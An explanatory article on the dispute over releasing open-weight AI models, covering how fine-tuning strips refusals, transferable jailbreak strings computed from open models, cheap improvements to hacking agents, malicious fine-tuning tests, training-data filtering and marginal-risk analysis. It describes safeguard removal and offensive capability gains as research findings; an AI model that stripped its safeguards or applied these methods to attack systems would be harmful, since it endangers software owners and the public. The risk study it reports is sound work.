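# Open-weight models and downstream modification: the dispute between open-source developers and safety researchers

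## Open weights and the 2023 case for holding some models back

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and from then on they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API). This is a closed model. Others put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes an open-weight model. Open-source developers and AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether weights should still be released this way as models become more capable.

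Much of the disagreement concerns what people do to a model after its release. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It changes the model's weights, and people use it to adapt a general model to uses such as legal drafting or a language with few speakers. A scaffold is software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that a model that answers one prompt at a time can work through a long job. It does not change the weights. Fine-tuning and scaffolding both count as downstream modification when someone other than the developer does them. Safeguards are measures against misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor customers' accounts for signs of abuse.

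A company that serves a closed model from its own machines controls all of these safeguards. Once people can download the model, each of them decides whether to run a filter, and the developer has no accounts to monitor. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo them. The developer also can no longer recall a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

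### Open-weight and open source

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source". When Meta announced its language model Llama 2 in July 2023, Fortune (2023) described it as open source, with a caveat in the fine print. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The agreement also barred anyone from using the model or its output to improve a rival language model. An attached policy prohibited military work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other uses.

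The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta's licence discriminated both against persons or groups and against fields of activity, which an open-source licence may not do. OSI defends the rule on the grounds that nobody knows in advance which uses will turn out to be good. The Linux kernel, for example, came to be used in medical devices and rockets because its licence allowed it. A year later, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made the same complaint about the Llama 3 licences, which by then also excluded people in the European Union. Most developers who publish weights also withhold the training data and training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers the term "open-weight" for most public releases.

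A model's licence matters less for safety than whether the public can download its weights. Once the weights are public, developers can hardly trace breaches of the licence, and someone planning serious harm will not be deterred by Meta's terms of use. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets licensing aside for these reasons. It uses "open-source" to mean any model whose architecture and weights the public can download free of charge, that is, an open-weight model.

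### The argument of Seger and colleagues

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a report in September 2023, two months after Llama 2 was released. The report argues that openness has so far done more good than harm in software and in most AI development. But for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, it argues, the risks may outweigh the benefits, and developers should not release the weights of those models, "at least not initially".

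Seger and colleagues use "highly capable" to mean models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoid the more common word "frontier" because a model that is no longer among the most capable can still be dangerous. They are most concerned about significant physical harm and disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

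Such harms weigh more heavily in a release decision because nobody can undo a release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find the file elsewhere or may already have it. There is little dispute about this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly from inside Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, also describes release as irreversible and notes that the developer cannot see what users do afterward.

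Seger and colleagues explain how access to weights makes misuse easier. Content filters are separate software that the developer attaches to a model, so a person who runs the model privately can leave them out. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer trained away before release, or add new ones. Adding abilities is harder than removing safeguards because it takes a suitable data set, computing power and, by their estimate, roughly the skill taught in a graduate course in machine learning. One model's weights can also expose weaknesses in others. In 2023 researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made models comply with harmful requests, and the strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

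All this would matter less if only rich organisations could run a capable model, but the report's worked example shows that running one costs far less than training it. Meta stated that training the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, took 1,720,320 hours of computing on A100 chips. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. The finished weights fill about 129 gigabytes and fit on two such chips, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour in total. The lower training estimate would pay for about 430,000 hours, or 49 years, of continuous use.

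The calculation includes only the cost of chip time. Adding salaries, data and failed experiments would raise the cost of training and widen the gap. But $4 an hour pays only for using the model unmodified. Fine-tuning costs extra, though far less than training from scratch, and so does running a model at scale. Seger and colleagues reply that some attacks may need only a few good answers, such as one critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure software. Models have also grown since 2023. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models now takes enough computing power and expertise to confine this risk mainly to well-resourced actors. If so, the 2023 example fits mid-sized models better than frontier ones.

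Most people who build on a model mean no harm, but its flaws affect them too. Every product built on the model inherits its biases and its weaknesses to hostile prompts. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users of ordinary software also neglect updates, but they at least benefit from installing them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives users who want that ability a reason to keep the old version.

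Seger and colleagues already counted scaffolds as a source of new abilities. Their examples include AutoGPT, a program that lets a model write and answer its own follow-up prompts to pursue a larger goal, and ChemCrow, which joins a language model to 17 expert-designed chemistry tools. ChemCrow's makers noted that it helps experts and lowers barriers for non-experts. Testing the bare model before release will therefore miss some of what people later get it to do. This also applies to closed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which AutoGPT ran on. But Seger and colleagues point out that a company can monitor what people do through its API, and loses that ability when people run published weights themselves.

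### Whether publication favours attackers

Publishing software code and known flaws tends to help the people who repair systems more than the people who attack them, which is a strong argument for openness in software. Seger and colleagues doubt that this argument carries over to AI, even though defenders can download a model too. They draw their reasons from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which came out of a dispute over OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Critics answered with the computer security maxims that attackers will build their own anyway and that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe asked under what conditions such maxims are true, and Seger and colleagues condense the answer into five factors.

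One is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the item without publication. Software flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know of one before anyone announces it, but few attackers could train a large model. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use something but not produce it. They add that published weights are most helpful to people who can't afford to train a model.

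Absorption and application capacity is the ability to put published material to use. A theoretical paper is hard to put to use, whereas weights come ready to run. Resources for solution-finding, meaning how many more people will work on defences once something is public, is a factor that favours openness more. Seger and colleagues grant that a wide community of outside testers finds problems that a single company would miss, but they add that research into the safety flaws of models is slow and expensive.

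The argument depends mostly on the two remaining factors, the availability of effective solutions and the difficulty of distributing them. A software patch often takes weeks to write, but it usually fixes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Developers of AI models often cannot find the source of a fault because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. Many misuses also exploit human habits rather than code. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

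In an analysis they call preliminary, Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively argue" that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues report this as a prediction that the balance will tilt towards attackers as models grow more capable, which goes further than the 2020 paper's comparison with computer security. They also call their own conclusion tentative, because the balance varies with the model, the use and the components released, and defences may improve. Neither work measures the balance. The five factors are a good reason not to assume that what holds for software holds for AI, but they cannot show that any particular release does more harm than good.

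Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to disregard whether another group will soon publish the same thing, or whether a publication adds little to what is already out, and to ask instead what policy they would want across the whole field. The marginal-risk approach that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 takes the opposite position, and much of the later dispute stems from this difference.

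### Alternatives to release, and their costs

The main alternative to open release is structured access, which Shevlane named in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer lets people use a system, usually through a cloud service, but limits what they may do with it and prevents them from altering or copying it. Seger and colleagues ask how far other arrangements could provide each of three benefits that people expect from open release.

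For outside scrutiny, they propose vetted auditors, hired teams who try to make the model misbehave, rewards for members of the public who report failures, and staged release. In their form of staged release, a developer offers increasingly large versions of a model through an API and watches what users do with each. They acknowledge that this delays the benefits and may lose customers to rivals who do not wait, and that a company free to choose its auditor can choose a friendly one. When OpenAI offered public rewards for ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had not already found.

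For research, the substitutes for open weights are special APIs with deeper access and "gated" downloads for approved groups. Some research on models' inner mechanisms needs nearly full access to the weights, which ordinary APIs do not give. A researcher who depends on a company's permission may also end up studying only what the company permits. Gated copies can leak, as happened when Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to approved researchers and they were on the public internet within about a week.

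The third benefit is the spread of control over AI beyond a few firms. As substitutes for open release, Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, more democratic company boards and government regulation. They argue that open release by itself gives the public little say over how AI is governed. They may be right, but their substitutes are weakest for this benefit, because none of them gives a small company or a university a model it can run and change without asking permission.

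Seger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and governments accept that some models will be too risky to release at first. Before releasing a model, developers should rigorously assess the risks, including what fine-tuning could do to it, and consider the alternatives. Standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which components are safe to publish and when. Where the stakes are high enough, governments should enforce such rules through liability or regulation. But Seger and colleagues warn that liability cannot stop a release in advance, and that regulation is costly and open to capture by companies that cite safety to hold back competitors.

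Open-weight developers have since adopted some of this. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy under which, if a model is meant for open release, the company tests it without the filters of its hosted service. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), if a model matches the most advanced models in a dangerous field, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if evaluation shows a sufficient margin of safety.

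In 2023 the case for holding some models back was a warning about future models. Seger and colleagues conceded that the models of the day had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, and said in a footnote that they were neither calling existing models too risky nor predicting how risky the next generation would be. In the main text they went further, calling it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose such risks. By 2026 several developers of closed models had reported that their systems were approaching critical thresholds. Casper and colleagues, Seger among them, put open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones and concluded that they could soon cross such thresholds too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if developers published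 their weights, even with safeguards in place.

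## What fine-tuning and scaffolding add, and what can resist them

The 2023 warning depended on the claim that outsiders can make a published model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. They can try to do this by training away the model's refusals, so that it does whatever it is already capable of. They can also train it further in a dangerous field, which may make it more capable, or build a better scaffold without changing the weights.

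Removing refusals is the easiest modification. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed them from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. Other people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, including several derived from DeepSeek's R1, so users can often download one ready-made. Trained refusals in an open-weight model therefore stop casual users at most. Most of the research concerns the harder question of how much ability outsiders can add.

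### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains in ability are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the computation needed to train an equally good model without the fine-tuning or scaffold, divided by the computation used to train the original model. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the test score as much as using five times the training computation would have.

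One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, or about 20 times as many. The gain on these tests was therefore at least 20, while the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original computation. On translation the gain was 1, meaning no improvement, although the model had a translation tool.

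For scaffolding, Davidson and colleagues cite LATS, a program that lets a model try several approaches to a problem, test its own code and return to an earlier step when one fails. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt, on a set of programming problems. They estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS exceeds that of a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS required no further training, but it made each answer about 80 times more expensive. The added expense is small for a person who needs a single good answer, though it would be heavy for a service with millions of users.

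These numbers describe models that are now long out of date. Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running their own experiments, and they say they have little confidence in any single estimate. The overall pattern is still fairly clear. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically required less than 1% as much compute as the original training. But a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not make a small model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training. The gains from asking a model to reason step by step were also smaller when they repeated the calculation with newer models. The measure fails for tasks the model cannot do at all on its own, such as those that need a scaffold to connect it to laboratory robots.

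They suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures at a level of ability somewhat below the one that looks dangerous. A closed-model developer can set a small buffer and tighten the rules when someone invents a better scaffold, but an open-weight developer has to allow for every later improvement at release.

### A hacking agent improved for under $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve a hacking agent, meaning a model whose scaffold lets it run commands and react to the results. Their hypothetical attacker can change the model and the scaffold but has only 8 hours of computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker gets no help from experts or a stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the agent's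 own attempts and from seeing which of them succeed. The researchers argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement because a successful break-in is usually obvious at once and may pay well enough to cover many failures.

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, and the main test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The researchers compared five ways of spending the budget. Only one, training the model on its own successful solutions, changed the weights. The others gave the agent more tries, more steps within each try, revised instructions after a failure, or a redesigned workflow.

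The original agent solved 58% of the puzzles in a single try. Revising the instructions after each failure was the best use of the budget, and it raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%.

Part of this gain comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any one of several tries succeeds. Suppose an agent solved a puzzle in 3 of 12 recorded runs. One run picked at random is a success 25% of the time, but three picked at random include at least one success 62% of the time. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can practise unnoticed, for instance on a copy of a program on a private computer, but not to one facing a login page that locks the account after a few failures. The second attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found more expensive. Training on 33 of the agent's own solutions raised its score on new puzzles, but training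 on them for longer made its solutions less varied, so repeated tries helped less.

The $36 figure applies to a mid-sized model and fairly easy puzzles, and that sum would buy little with the largest open-weight models of 2026. Most of the gain came without changing the weights, so a customer of a closed model could get much of it too, unless the provider noticed. Scaffolding is therefore a weaker reason than fine-tuning for withholding weights.

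A scaffold built for one model can also be used with another. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot ran its model mostly inside Claude Code, a scaffold that Anthropic built for its own models. Such a score measures the model and scaffold together, so it cannot show how much the scaffold added.

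### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test

Wallace and colleagues assumed a much richer attacker. They ran a malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible before release to measure the worst case. OpenAI published the results in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and ran it on the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

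They wanted to know whether the result would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

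For biology, they removed the refusals, gave the model a web browser and trained it on biological questions, including some they wrote to correct its weaknesses. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On OpenAI's own four tests, it scored one point above o3 in practical laboratory knowledge and below it in the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

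The training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate set written for professionals, where its score rose slightly but within the margin of error. It stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where an agent has to chain several steps together, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Other training methods and scaffolds added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

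OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product. The comparison with rival open-weight models counts against gpt-oss, because the researchers gave the rivals no malicious fine-tuning and so probably underestimated what they could do. Other features of the design favor gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that more elaborate scaffolds have done better in other studies.

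Modification helped more in biology than in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither could help much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed for more general reasons, wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so further training on hacking puzzles had little left to improve.

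That result depends on the starting model, because a model without those general weaknesses would fail for fewer reasons. Further training can add a great deal of hacking ability to an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3, the company's earlier open-weight model, with substantially more computation spent on training after the initial phase. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A version of K3.1 Pro with no restrictions on its training data solved 90.5%. But Moonshot is a leading AI company and trained the model across hundreds of kinds of task, which few outsiders could match. Nobody has published a comparable test of what an attacker with a million dollars could do with K3's weights. Wallace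 and colleagues expected their reassuring result to be temporary, writing that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Filtering the training data

If later training mostly brings out what a model can nearly do already, developers can try to limit what it can bring out by filtering dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse requests, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the model.

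In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make biological weapons. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would.

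This weakness matters because search tools are common, and anyone who downloads a model can attach one. The browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology test. Filtering can still force a malicious user to find and recognise the right documents, which may be a real obstacle for a novice. It offers less protection against people who already know what to look for.

Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology data sets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two performed about equally well in biology, so the researchers inferred that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the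 data. But they also list restoring the removed documents as something that might have made their worst-case model more dangerous.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered training data to limit its model's hacking ability. As the company increased the later training of K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its published weights to exceed the best existing models in hacking ability.

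In its launch post, Moonshot compared the filtered model with an otherwise similar version trained on the full data, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to produce a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control. Moonshot counted a task as solved if one of up to three attempts succeeded. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux…*, points out that the model received a hint and the vulnerable code in advance, so the result does not mean that the published model could break into eight out of ten programs chosen at random.

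Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. Moonshot's explanation is that a model which gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of steps also gets better at hacking, even without security training. If so, hacking ability is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons. A developer can remove specialised facts about pathogens and still have a good general model, but it can hardly remove programming from a model sold mainly for its programming ability.

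The cut did change the model's ranking among its rivals. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the published version does not. Moonshot did not want to remove the ability altogether, because organisations can use it to check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

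Nobody yet knows whether fine-tuning can restore the missing 9.5 points. Antipov notes that outside developers with the weights will be able to train the model further on specialised data, and that Moonshot has offered no independent evidence that its method would withstand this. There are two reasons to expect less resistance than O'Brien and colleagues found. They filtered everything their models learned from the beginning, whereas Moonshot filtered the later training of a model it had already built and published. Moonshot's model also still has the general programming skill from which the hacking ability seems to grow. The model's size, 2.8 trillion weights, probably deters amateurs more than the filtering does. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, so outside researchers with enough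 chips can now test whether fine-tuning restores the missing points.

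## How much danger a release adds

A modified model can be dangerous and still add little danger if the people who would misuse it already have other tools that work as well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the dispute should therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. The 25 authors include academics at Princeton and Stanford as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla. They told a commenter on the blog AI as Normal Technology that "marginal", a term that misled some readers, meant compared with closed models and the internet, not that the risk was low.

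Open-weight models differ from closed models in five ways. More people can get the model, they can customise it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, does not have to send patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and cannot easily monitor or moderate its use. These properties bring benefits as well as risks. A scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. But nobody can trace a model's biases back to its training data from the weights alone, and open developers generally miss the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their products.

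### Six steps and seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat analysis in computer security. Take scam emails tailored to the recipient as an example. The analyst first names the threat and the attacker, perhaps a low-skilled fraudster who has a model write the emails. The second and third steps are to assess how much damage such emails already do without open models, and how well spam filters and other protections already stop them. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. A model that writes convincing emails adds little risk if filters catch them as reliably as they catch emails written by people. Fifth, the analyst judges how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, and last, states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

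They then used these steps to assess one published study on each of seven kinds of misuse. Only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered all six steps in full. A study of biological weapons, for example, did not compare the information a would-be attacker could get from a model with what is available on the internet. Two experiments from early 2024 made this comparison and found that the language models of the time gave no significant advantage in getting the information.

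Kapoor and colleagues assessed only the cybersecurity part of the report by Seger and colleagues, and rated it poorly. They found three of the six steps partly done: naming the threat, describing existing defences and judging how easily defenders could respond. They found the other three missing because the report did not describe how common or harmful malware attacks already were, offer evidence that open models had contributed to any, or state core assumptions such as the attackers' resources.

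An incomplete study may still be right. Kapoor and colleagues say only that such studies do not by themselves show that open models have increased the risk. The scoring is also a little harsh on Seger and colleagues, who were warning about models that did not exist yet and could not have caused incidents by 2023. But they named no attacker and gave no baseline, so readers had little way to check their forecast.

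### Two threats, two answers

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats themselves, one of which was the use of models to find security flaws in software automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools, offer rewards for reported flaws and protect a system in several layers. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. A closed model did not seem much safer, because a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a recently discovered flaw, both models found it. The researchers rated the marginal risk as low, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can use models to watch for attacks.

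The other threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent. The marginal risk was considerable, even though people had long made these images with Photoshop and an older tool on Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, others can use it without expertise. Developers of closed models can block such requests. Many open models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Websites can remove the images and the tuned models, but people can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. Safeguards in future models would not help with the ones already released.

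The framework cannot settle whether to release a model, as its authors acknowledge. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, or for counting what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It covers only known threats and excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over. It can show that model developers and social media companies need to cooperate, but it cannot make them do so.

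In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models against a baseline.

### One release against three baselines

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

The estimate of added danger depends heavily on which baseline, or picture of the world without the release, the analyst picks. One example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards taking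 control of that software. K3 scored 32%, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage, reports 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

| Baseline | Score under the baseline | Difference for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Not measured; probably near 0% for a novice | Up to about 32 points more |
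| Leading closed models, safeguards off | 76.2% | 44 points less |
| Leading closed models, if the provider blocks all such work | 0% | About 32 points more |
| Best earlier open-weight model | 24% | About 8 points more |

The closed-model baseline has two rows because the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The true figure for a closed model lies between the two rows, depending on how well its safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well. K3 adds much less danger when the attacker is an expert who could write the exploit anyway.

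These are test scores, used as a proxy for risk because nobody can measure it directly. They do not show how many people would attack or how well their targets would be defended.

Developers of open-weight models often use the last baseline, existing open models. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publication. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, used existing open-weight models as its main baseline for Inkling, which it released in July 2026.

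Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling and a smaller version on dangerous knowledge, on general misuse and on harmful prompts in 17 languages, according to its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, and its model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, mentions tests on versions with refusals suppressed. In the company's own tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already pose.

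The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, might make an existing harmful ability easier to use. For stronger models, it proposes widening access in stages, through a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and early access for vetted defenders, and choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each stage. A model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once defences improve. But the company made the Inkling judgement itself, and comparison with earlier open models cannot show whether those models were safe to release.

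### Whether small increments add up

Total risk can grow without limit even if each release is allowed to add only a little to the risk left by the one before. If each new model raises the risk by 5%, then after 20 releases the risk is about 2.65 times its starting level, although no single developer did anything that looked alarming.

Many people have objected that small increases in risk can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and argues that a company or regulator must first set a tolerable level of risk, or these increases could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope", because developers can withdraw a closed model when the total risk gets too high, but open models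 stay in the baseline for good.

The baseline for judging added danger can move quickly. Even after filtering, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the company's hacking tasks as K3 had a few months earlier. Moonshot could still say that K3.1 Pro did not exceed the best existing models, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher.

The objection applies less to Kapoor and colleagues than to many developers who borrow their term "marginal risk". The second and third steps of their framework describe a world without open models, so new open releases cannot raise the baseline, although new closed models can because the framework counts them as existing technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests that developers at least say whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the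 most dangerous models already available. Its review of company safety policies found them inconsistent on this point.

One reply, from the *International AI Safety Report* itself, is that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable, but this works only if defences improve as fast as models do. Another is that a developer who holds back a model prevents little if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers. This fairly describes one company's choice, but the argument fails when every company reasons the same way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, warns that one company's lower standards can lead many others to lower theirs at once. It adds that harms such as bad medical advice probably grow with the number of users, so matching a careless rival can increase the total harm. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that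 "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks. Comparison with existing open models is therefore useful for estimating the effect of one release, but a rule for the whole industry also needs a fixed limit.

### The hacking verdict after 2024

Kapoor and colleagues gave automated flaw-finding a low rating. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

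In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a sharp rise in the ability to exploit flaws. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

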